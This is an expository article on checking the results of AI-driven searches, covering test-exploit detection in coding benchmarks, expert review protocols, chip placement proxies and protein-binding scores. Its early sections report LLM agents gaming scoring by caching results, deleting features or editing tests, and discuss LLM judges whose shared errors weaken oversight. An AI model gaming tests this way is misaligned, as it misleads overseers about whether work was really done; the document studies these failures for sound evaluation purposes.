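GSO is a benchmark in which LLM agents speed up real software projects. A solution counts if it keeps the program correct and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a detector that gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the agent's change and a list of criteria, then takes the majority verdict from several judgements. On average, the detector labelled 30% of a model's attempts as exploits, and 18% of attempts were labelled as exploits but passed the correctness tests. The tests therefore stopped only about two fifths of the labelled exploits. Some exploits stored earlier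 results, and others deleted features to save time.

The requirement for near-expert speed removed many of the remaining exploits, so 18% is not the share of wrongly accepted solutions. The labels also depend on GPT-5. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of flagged cases, which limits false alarms but reveals little about the exploits the detector missed.

A smaller study, *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), found that an LLM judge worked very well and that held-out tests added little. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the test files, but held out up to ten of each problem's test cases. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were exploits, three used rules of thumb that do not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that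 were too slow or missed a special case. The GPT-5 judge correctly recognised the four honest attempts. Three other solutions used rules of thumb that passed the held-out tests too.

On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit. However, the reported rates imply that the solutions used to compare judges included only four known exploits on those problems, three by Claude Code and one by Codex. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Gabor and colleagues also checked only some of the solutions that raised no alarm, so they may have missed some exploits. They warn that judges are likely to do worse on larger programs.

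In kernel searches, by contrast, about 30% of Gallego's apparent gains failed on new configurations. A list of memorised answers is easy to see in a short contest program, which only has to be correct. A kernel also has to be fast, and reading it may not show how much speed it will lose at another size. Exploits also don't always look unusual in the code. Ordinary kernels start with an unfilled output array too, so a reader has to notice that one element is never written and know what the evaluator left in memory.

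The hidden contest cases were also a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so a rule that worked on most of the pool could pass both. Gallego instead chose configurations that differed from those in the search. Each contest agent also had only ten minutes and submitted one solution, whereas a long search scores thousands of candidates with the evaluator and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which favours any exploit that appears.

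Exploitation rates on one benchmark are a poor guide to rates on another. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another.

### Exact checks in mathematics

In some mathematical searches, the evaluator can check the result itself exactly. An algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with R multiplications corresponds to R triples of vectors u_r, v_r and w_r that satisfy

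Σ_r u_r[i]·v_r[j]·w_r[k] = T[i,j,k]

for every i, j and k from 1 to 16. T is a fixed table of 4,096 zeros and ones. AlphaEvolve's programs looked for the vectors by numerical optimisation, which gives only approximate values. Novikov and colleagues' evaluator therefore rounded the entries to the nearest whole or half number and checked whether the rounded values satisfied the equations exactly. This confirmed an algorithm for complex-valued matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

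The rounding matters because an approximate solution can exist where no exact one does. A simpler case is writing x²y as a combination of cubes. Two cubes come very close:

((x + εy)³ − x³) / (3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3

The error shrinks towards zero as ε does, but no two cubes give x²y exactly. An exact formula needs three: x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³) / 6. An evaluator that accepted an error of one in a million would wrongly accept two, and a search that minimizes the number of cubes would exploit this. Approximate algorithms for matrix multiplication can have the same problem.

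The evaluators that Georgiev and colleagues described, which test a condition only on a finite grid, have a similar fault, but a safety margin can repair it. Suppose a function f must never be negative, its slope is never steeper than L, and the test points are a distance h apart. Between test points, f can be at most L·h/2 lower than at the nearest one, so if the evaluator requires f to be at least L·h/2 at every test point, f cannot be negative between them. With L = 10 and h = 0.001, the margin is 0.005. Someone still has to prove the bound L, and the evaluator must also allow for rounding errors. Interval arithmetic does this by computing a range that is certain to contain each true value.

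The search can supply a construction for a claim about infinitely many cases, but the claim also needs a proof. In Georgiev and colleagues' work on one problem about sets of points in finite number systems, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system wrote a general proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A computer-checked proof establishes only the statement written in the formal language. A reader has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematician intended, because a missing condition or a wrong definition can make it trivial. The reader should also check for extra assumptions and the placeholders that Lean accepts in unfinished proofs. Experts have to judge whether the result is new and important. Practical value needs a separate check, because an algorithm with fewer multiplications may still run slower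 if it needs more additions or moves more data.

### Agents that write their own tests

Some systems let an LLM write the evaluator as well as the candidate. *CompoundingKernel* lists KernelFalcon as a kernel-writing system that relies on test code written by an LLM. If the LLM misinterprets the task, the same mistake can appear in both the kernel and the test.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, an LLM revised both the program and the tests that scored it. The researchers measured the programs separately in hidden games with slightly different conditions, such as actions that sometimes repeated. They ran seven LLMs on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the LLM's own tests, but 15 of them played worse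 than random in the hidden games. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost 21–0, only 0.3 points worse than random play. Such a gap between test scores and actual play can arise without deliberate cheating if the tests are too easy or cover the wrong situations.

Stricter rules for the LLM's own tests did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried two rules, one that allowed only changes that made the tests stricter and one that required each new program to beat a trivial one. On the game Breakout, each rule lowered final scores for four of six LLMs compared with having no rule.

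They then added an outside audit, which compares the new program with the current one in hidden games. If the current program's audit score is b, the audit accepts a new program with score c only if

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ·|b|),

where δ_min and ρ set how large a drop to tolerate. The LLM learns only whether the audit accepted the program. On Breakout, the final scores were higher than without protection for all six LLMs, rising from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. When the LLM could also see the audit scores, the results were worse for five of the six and equal for the other. Each average comes from only three runs, which often differed widely.

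When each system proposed the same number of programs, the average Breakout score across four LLMs was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the outside audit. A system that relied on the LLM's own tests but kept the current version when a new one failed them scored 13.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to reject a change and keep the earlier version, rather than from the outside audit.

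Ten accept-or-reject answers give the LLM little information for fitting its programs to the audit. But the audit can be wrong because it uses a limited number of games. In one run, it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the separate hidden games from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the weaker program stayed in place.

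## Getting experts to review the candidate

The tests described so far compare a candidate's output with answers or rules that somebody wrote beforehand. An expert can also find fault with those answers and rules. Suppose a scheduling rule does well on held-out weeks, and a separately written simulator confirms its score. An operator who reads the code may still notice that the rule makes small customers wait for days, which nobody had thought to forbid.

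Expert review is most useful for four questions that a fitness score doesn't answer.

| Question | What the reviewer needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task statement ask for the right thing? | The original purpose, from the person who wanted the result | A scheduling rule that meets every written requirement by delaying small customers |
| Is the result new? | Time to search the literature | A "new" proof of something in an old paper |
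| Can people maintain it? | The full code and the project it will join | A patch that works but ignores the project's standards |
| Will it hold for inputs nobody tested? | The code and a list of the tested inputs | The covering-array model that finds only solutions of one form |

The questions that matter depend on the purpose of the search. A company that wants a faster kernel has little reason to ask whether the idea is new, but a mathematician has to know that before announcing a theorem.

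### Setting up the review

1. The team freezes the candidate and chooses reviewers who took no part in the search and gain nothing from its success. For code, a good choice is somebody who would have to maintain it.
2. It removes the fitness score and, where possible, any sign of where the candidate came from.
3. It mixes the candidate with items of known quality, such as the current version, solutions by people and a few items with planted faults.
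4. It gives the reviewers a written rubric that asks for a separate verdict on each question, with the line of code or step of the proof that supports it.
5. Each reviewer submits a verdict before seeing anyone else's.
6. The team calculates how far the reviewers agree, then lets them discuss the disagreements. It reports the verdicts from before and after the discussion.

A reviewer who knows that a candidate scored 30% above the baseline may look less carefully for faults. Hiding the candidate's origin often works only partly, because LLM-written code has recognisable patterns.

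The items of known quality can be used to measure how reliable the reviewers' verdicts are. If the reviewers also reject a third of the human solutions, their rejection of the candidate is weaker evidence against it. If they find 7 of 10 planted faults, their detection rate is about 70%, but the 95% interval is 40 to 89% because there are so few faults.

Reviewers' comments often improve a candidate, but once the team uses them to guide another search, that review is part of the search and no longer counts as validation. The revised candidate needs new reviewers, because the old ones are likely to focus on whether the team addressed their complaints.

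### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each accept or reject the same 50 patches.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| A rejects | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 38 patches, or 76%. Both accept most patches, however, so they would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. In that case both would accept 0.74 × 0.70 = 51.8% of the patches and both would reject 0.26 × 0.30 = 7.8%, for a total of 59.6%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

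κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41

Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The same 76% raw agreement would give κ = 0.52 if each reviewer accepted half of the patches, but −0.14 if each accepted 44 of the 50 and they never rejected the same one.

With 50 patches, the standard error of κ in this example is about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.70. A low κ can mean that the rubric is vague or that the patches are too similar in quality to tell apart. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because people with the same training can overlook the same fault.

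### Software patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported to open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a proposed code change), and automated tests determine whether it succeeds. METR (2026) examined whether the people who maintain these projects would accept patches that pass. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models. METR did not tell them where any patch came from, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted.

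The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68 to avoid blaming the AI for every rejection of an AI patch. The models' average pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

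METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the human baseline, which comes from only 47 patches. The baseline's 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and a baseline in that range would give an average gap of 15 to 29 points. So the gap is real for these maintainers, but its size is uncertain.

Some rejections concerned style or the project's coding standards. In others, the maintainer found that the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single maintainer, so the difference could equally be due to a strict reviewer or a demanding project. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so the main design doesn't provide the paired verdicts needed for kappa.

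METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 problems, and found a good patch for only one problem. Even a random sample this small would be consistent with a true rate of up to 19%, and METR did not choose its sample at random. OpenAI has warned that tests written for one particular change can be too strict for other valid solutions, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Wrongly failed patches would make the true gap smaller, although METR found similar results when it corrected for its estimate of how often they occur.

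The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since those were already in the projects' code. The maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people normally revise a patch after comments, so the study measures first drafts by models released up to 2025. A team can often get a rejected patch repaired, but a patch that passes the tests isn't necessarily ready to merge.

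### From 700 open problems to five new solutions

Reviewers have a different task in mathematics, where an answer can be correct and still useless. Thomas Bloom maintains a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that ran an AI system on 700 problems listed there as open. An AI verifier filtered the answers, and human experts graded the ones that passed.

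| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Candidate answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that the experts could grade | 200 | 94% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 32% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 21% |
| Solutions that seemed new | 5 | 38% |

Because of the verifier, the experts did not have to read answers to 488 problems, but 137 of the 200 answers they graded were wrong. These figures do not show how many correct answers the verifier rejected.

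Another 50 answers were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant. One example is Problem 75, which concerns graphs that need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) if linked points must have different colours. In a stronger version, every group of n points must also contain at least a fixed fraction of n points with no two linked. The statement the AI answered left out the condition that the whole graph has only ℵ₁ points, and the AI's graph has more.

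The experts found other faults in the same answer. One step was invalid, and they repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. They also removed a made-up reference. The main result was essentially in a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, which the AI had not cited.

Checking novelty was the hardest part of the review. Eight of the 13 useful answers already had solutions in the literature. A week after posting the paper, the researchers moved Problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries, leaving five new ones. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without naming the source.

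A computer-checked proof would have helped with the 137 wrong answers, but not with intent or novelty. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, and another system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of these problems, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

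People had already misunderstood the word "open." In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing papers. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" in his database means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

Novelty can also be a matter of degree. Scientific American describes a result by OpenAI's Astra model whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A rubric is therefore more informative if reviewers use it to identify the closest known result and what the candidate adds to it than if they use it to judge whether the candidate is new.

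### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean.

Even for those results, specialists have to compare the Lean statement with the manuscript, because the two may not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the accompanying paper for a separate OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer check supports a different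 proof from the one in the paper.

More than half of the main results rest on a written proof alone. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

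Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts do not give an error rate, because nobody could have read them all in a day. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

By 29 November, the later verdicts were still mostly individual readers' impressions. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician called some of the texts AI rubbish, and a third found that the papers he looked at cited other researchers better.

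Specialists could get a better estimate by examining 60 unformalised families chosen at random. If they found serious errors in six, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 5% to 20%. They should sample families instead of single manuscripts because the withdrawals showed that one error can spread through related papers.

Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The 722 manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Selecting results for significance can raise the share of errors, because a wrong proof can appear to establish something more striking than a correct one could.

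### Research papers graded by the original authors

Most machine learning research has no formal proof to check, and its value depends on many choices about questions, data and experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had already written. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

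The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate GPU credits. They completed the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one paper, the agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "proof by example".

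Two cases can show how a system fails, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Even if experts would accept 78% of such papers in the long run, two independent attempts would both fail about 5% of the time. A rerun of one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar failures, so the failures probably did not come only from the original model or its software, but the rerun added no new question.

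The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also graded no human papers for comparison, so there is no human baseline like METR's 68%. But some of their criticisms do not depend on taste. Anyone can check that a conclusion goes beyond the experiments or that the paper exceeds the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge them, although one of the agent's papers remained private.

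Blind review by a conference would avoid some of these biases, but its verdicts are noisy. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures fit an acceptance rate of about 25%. At that rate, two unrelated committees would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of papers by chance. The NeurIPS committees agreed on about 75%, so Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.33.

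Repeated submission is dangerous when reviews are this noisy. If a poor candidate has a 20% chance of acceptance at each review, five independent reviews give it a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. A team should report every review it requested, just as it should count every candidate that could have won the search.

### Missed errors, tired reviewers and persuasive write-ups

Specialists can be confident and wrong, especially about their own organisation's work. In February 2026 OpenAI posted answers to the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after outside feedback the company still considered at least five answers likely to be correct, but that one it had been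 confident about turned out to be wrong.

Reviewers who see many versions of the same thing may also become stricter, more lenient or careless. METR checked for this because its maintainers saw patches for the same problem in several waves. The estimated acceptance rate rose by 1.6 points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7. This gives no sign of drift, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6 points per wave to a rise of 9, so it doesn't rule out a large change over several waves. Showing each reviewer the patches in a different random order would keep drift from favouring one model, even if nobody can measure it.

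A fluent explanation can make a weak candidate look sound, and LLMs can produce one for any candidate. A bad explanation can also make a sound candidate look weak. Roland Bauerschmidt, the mathematician who called some of OpenAI's manuscripts rubbish, said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, but their proofs may still be correct.

To limit both effects, the team can have reviewers judge the code or proof first, then give them the explanation and record any change of verdict. With enough reviewers, the team can instead give a random half the explanation from the start. If that half accepts more of the candidates with planted faults than the other half does, the explanation is misleading reviewers.

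### Language models as reviewers

An LLM can review thousands of candidates without tiring. An LLM judge recognised most exploits in short contest programs. Its verdict is independent evidence only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the LLM that wrote the candidate.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes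 became more similar as models improved. Much of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, so it applies only indirectly to reviews of code or proofs.

Shared errors can cancel most of the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose each of three LLM reviewers misses 30% of faults. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 0.3³ = 2.7%. But suppose all three miss the same 20% of faults, and each independently misses one eighth of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30%, but together they miss slightly more than 20%, and more reviewers of the same kind can't bring this below 20%.

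The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the same objections as the human experts but judged the papers more leniently. They also listed the most serious objections among numerous minor points. Over fifteen rounds, the reviewer built into the agents' software never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much less favourable, and the agents gave too much weight to the favourable review. Both papers were poor, so the study cannot show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

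A team can measure how often a human and an LLM miss the same faults by planting 100 faults in its own material and having each review it separately. If the human misses 30 and the LLM misses 20, they would both miss about six if their misses were independent. If they both miss 15, the LLM finds only half of the faults the human missed, compared with 80% of all the faults. It may still help by pointing out possible faults for the human to check, but the team shouldn't count its approval as a second expert's verdict.

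## Measuring the candidate on hardware or in the laboratory

Suppose a search designs a circuit to use as little power as possible, based on a simulator's estimates. If the simulator doesn't model the extra current that leaks through transistors when they get hot, the search may choose a circuit that packs its busiest parts into one hot corner. Simulating that circuit on new workloads would omit the same leakage. A power meter on the finished chip measures total power, including this leakage, even if nobody on the team has thought of it.

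Instruments make errors too, but usually not the same ones as the simulator. The larger risk is that the search has already used the hardware to score candidates. AlphaEvolve tuned a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Google's Gemini models by timing candidates on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Those times were the fitness score, so another run on the same chips with the same inputs would only repeat a measurement the search had already used. Novikov and colleagues kept half of the input sizes they had collected out of the search to test how well the result generalised. They report an average speedup of 23% "across all kernels", which may include sizes from the search. Measurements on real hardware can also be wrong, as they were for the GPU kernels that got falsely fast times.

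### Planning the measurement

1. The team verifies the candidate's function before building anything, because a fault is much cheaper to fix in a design file than in silicon.
2. It builds several finalists and the baseline in the same batch.
3. It randomises the order of measurement and the position of each item on the test board or laboratory plate.
4. It repeats the measurements on several devices or batches.
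5. Someone outside the search reads the results under coded labels, using a rule written in advance.

Random order matters because instruments drift. If a sensor's readings fall by 2% during the day, and the team measures the baseline in the morning and the candidate in the afternoon, the candidate may appear to save up to 2% even if it saves nothing.

Repeats on one device can't replace measurements on several. Let a be the standard deviation between devices and b the standard deviation between repeats on one device. With D devices and R repeats on each, the standard error of the average is

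√(a²/D + b²/(D·R)).

If the standard deviation is 3% between chips and 1% between repeats on the same chip, 100 repeats on one chip give a standard error of 3.0%, while one measurement on each of ten chips gives 1.0%. When the candidate and the baseline can run on the same device, as two kernels can on one GPU, comparing them within each device removes most of the variation between devices.

A baseline measured in another laboratory is a poor substitute for one measured in the same batch as the candidate. *MoLRSI* (2026) compares antibacterial compounds chosen by an AI agent with compounds that experts chose in an earlier campaign. Of the agent's 107 compounds, 17 were hits (15.9%), compared with 21 of the experts' 241 (8.7%). The 95% interval for the difference in hit rate runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points. The researchers used the same activity threshold for both campaigns but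 did not assume that the laboratory protocols were identical, so the agent's choices, chance and the protocols could each explain the difference.

If the team uses these measurements to pick the best finalist, the winner's curse applies to them as well. Before reporting a gain, the team should measure that finalist again on devices or samples that were not used to choose it.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit for a Google TPU

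Chip designers describe circuits in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis software turns the description into logic gates. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit to reduce the circuit's area and power. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

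A circuit can have more bits than it needs. Suppose a circuit adds four products of 8-bit numbers. The largest possible total is 4 × 255² = 260,100, which fits in 18 bits because 2^18 = 262,144. If the circuit carries the total in 20 bits, the top two are always zero, and a designer can remove them along with their wiring. Removing a third bit would leave most totals correct but corrupt the largest ones.

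The rewritten circuit therefore had to pass functional verification, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. Novikov and colleagues do not name the verification methods, but a common one for such changes is equivalence checking. Software connects the original and rewritten circuits to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then either finds an input that produces a 1 or proves that none exists. Testing every input is often impractical, since two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

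Equivalence checking shows that the new circuit gives the same answers as the old one, but not that it uses less power. Google said in May 2025 that it had integrated the rewrite into an upcoming TPU. In a May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says that a circuit design from AlphaEvolve went into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. The two may be the same circuit, though Dean calls the design counterintuitive and the original paper calls the rewrite simple. Neither account gives a measurement of power, area or speed on a finished chip, so the public evidence supports only the claim that the rewrite was verified and integrated.

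Even a careful measurement might find no benefit from AlphaEvolve's Verilog rewrite. Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis tools later in the design process independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip might have had nearly the same gates without AlphaEvolve. A fair baseline is the old Verilog after the synthesis tools have processed it.

### How well placement scores predict the finished layout

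Placement software decides where each part of a chip goes. It usually places the macros first (large blocks such as memories), then the standard cells, which can number in the hundreds of thousands. Power, speed and area are known only after several more steps, including routing the wires, so searches tend to optimise a proxy that is quick to compute. A common proxy is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). To compute it, the software finds the smallest rectangle that contains each group of connected pins, then adds up the widths and heights of all the rectangles. Macro HPWL includes only the macros, so it can be computed as soon as they are placed.

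In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested six placement methods on ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits. They ran the remaining design steps on each layout with OpenROAD, an open-source set of design tools, and compared the results with those from OpenROAD's own macro placer. Five of the six methods beat OpenROAD on macro half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), an estimate of wire length, but the layouts from all six used more power on average and had a worse "worst slack", a measure of how late the latest signal arrives.

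Wang and colleagues describe macro HPWL as only weakly correlated with the final measures, and full HPWL as very strongly correlated with final wirelength. Their published averages for the seven methods, including OpenROAD, give these rank correlations:

| Proxy | Final wirelength | Power | Worst slack | Total slack | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro HPWL | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.29 |
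| Full HPWL | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.43 | −0.71 | 0.75 |

A positive correlation means that methods with a better proxy score also tended to do better on the final measure. Total slack is the sum of the delays of all late signals. With only seven methods, a correlation must be above about 0.79 or below about −0.79 to be statistically significant, and only the one between full HPWL and final wirelength meets that threshold. The negative correlations for timing may be due to chance, but these averages give no evidence that shorter wires made the circuits faster.

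On ariane133, one of the processors in the set, AutoDMP cut macro HPWL by 69% and final wirelength by 17% compared with OpenROAD, and also reduced area and power. But its latest signal missed the deadline by about twice as much. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools added fewer buffers, which are small signal amplifiers, when they repaired the timing. MaskPlace had the best timing even though it produced the longest wires.

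Another test concerned the placement method that Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021, which uses reinforcement learning to minimise a proxy cost. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), researchers ran commercial design software on 30 layouts of one Ariane processor design, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They compared the proxy cost with the final measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that the measures agree on 60% of the 435 pairs of layouts. The proxy cost correlated poorly with the final measures.

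Some of this weakness comes from comparing only good layouts, since similar layouts are harder to rank with any proxy than good and terrible ones are to tell apart. But a search's finalists all score well on the proxy, so choosing among them requires this harder comparison. *DiversePlace* (2026) addresses this by training a placer to produce a small set of layouts that have competitive HPWL but differ meaningfully, and leaving the choice until after the later design steps.

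All the "final" figures in these placement studies also come from software. They show how well a quick calculation predicts the result of a slower, more detailed one. Only measurements on manufactured chips can show how well the detailed calculation predicts their behavior.

### Two evolved devices

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published a well-known search that ran entirely on hardware. He evolved a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reprogrammed. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using 100 cells and no clock. Each candidate ran on the real chip, so there was no simulator to exploit.

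After several thousand generations, the circuit worked. Thompson then disabled cells one at a time to see which ones mattered. A few cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. Evolution had apparently used physical effects that digital models of the chip leave out. The circuit also performed worse when he loaded it into another part of the same chip, and it worked properly only over a temperature range of about 10°C.

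Thompson's circuit had overfitted to one patch of silicon at the temperatures of one laboratory, so measuring it again on that patch in that laboratory would have confirmed its score. He later scored candidates on several chips under different conditions. This makes such overfitting harder, but a final test still needs chips that the search has never used.

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed small antennas for three miniature satellites. Engineers ran an evolutionary search that scored antenna shapes with a radio simulator and arrived at a design that looks like a bent paper clip. They then built prototypes and measured them in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections don't disturb the readings. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, they ran the search again and measured the new design too. The satellites flew with the new design in March 2006.

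Measurements in the chamber could have exposed errors in the simulator's model of the wires or in how the bends were made. Checking whether the antenna would survive launch requires separate vibration and temperature tests.

### Computed scores and protein binding

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Design software proposes new binders, and a model such as AlphaFold predicts the structure each one would form with the target. Most searches use the model's confidence in that structure as the fitness score. A laboratory still has to make the protein and test whether it binds, because the model's confidence does not measure binding.

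*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Overath and colleagues, compiled 3,766 laboratory-tested designs for 15 targets. A later analysis used 3,532 of them, covering 13 targets, and 391 of those bound, a success rate of about 11%. Overath and colleagues calculated more than 200 features for each design to see which predicted success.

The best scores concerned the interface between the two proteins. AlphaFold 3 estimates the error in its predicted relative position of any two amino acids. An older score, ipAE, averages these expected errors across the interface. A newer one, ipSAE, counts only the pairs with a small expected error and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. Overath and colleagues compared the scores by average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the true binders are. If a list's only two binders rank first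 and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The average precision of ipSAE was 1.4 times that of ipAE. Adding physical measures, such as how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further.

No single predictor finds all the binders. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used older laboratory results for designs that had not been filtered with AlphaFold before testing, and listed the 1% of designs that each predictor scored highest. The lists contained largely different true binders, and only a small fraction appeared on several lists. A team that tests only the designs that every predictor ranks highly will therefore discard most of the binders. Taking some designs from each predictor's list would include more of them.

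A score that predicted binding in old data may also stop doing so once searches optimise it. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes the history of one such filter. AlphaProteo's developers chose three AlphaFold 2 thresholds that fitted the same older laboratory results. A later design system, Complexa, uses those thresholds to define computational success. Its designs can meet them without binding, and only new laboratory tests can measure how often this happens.

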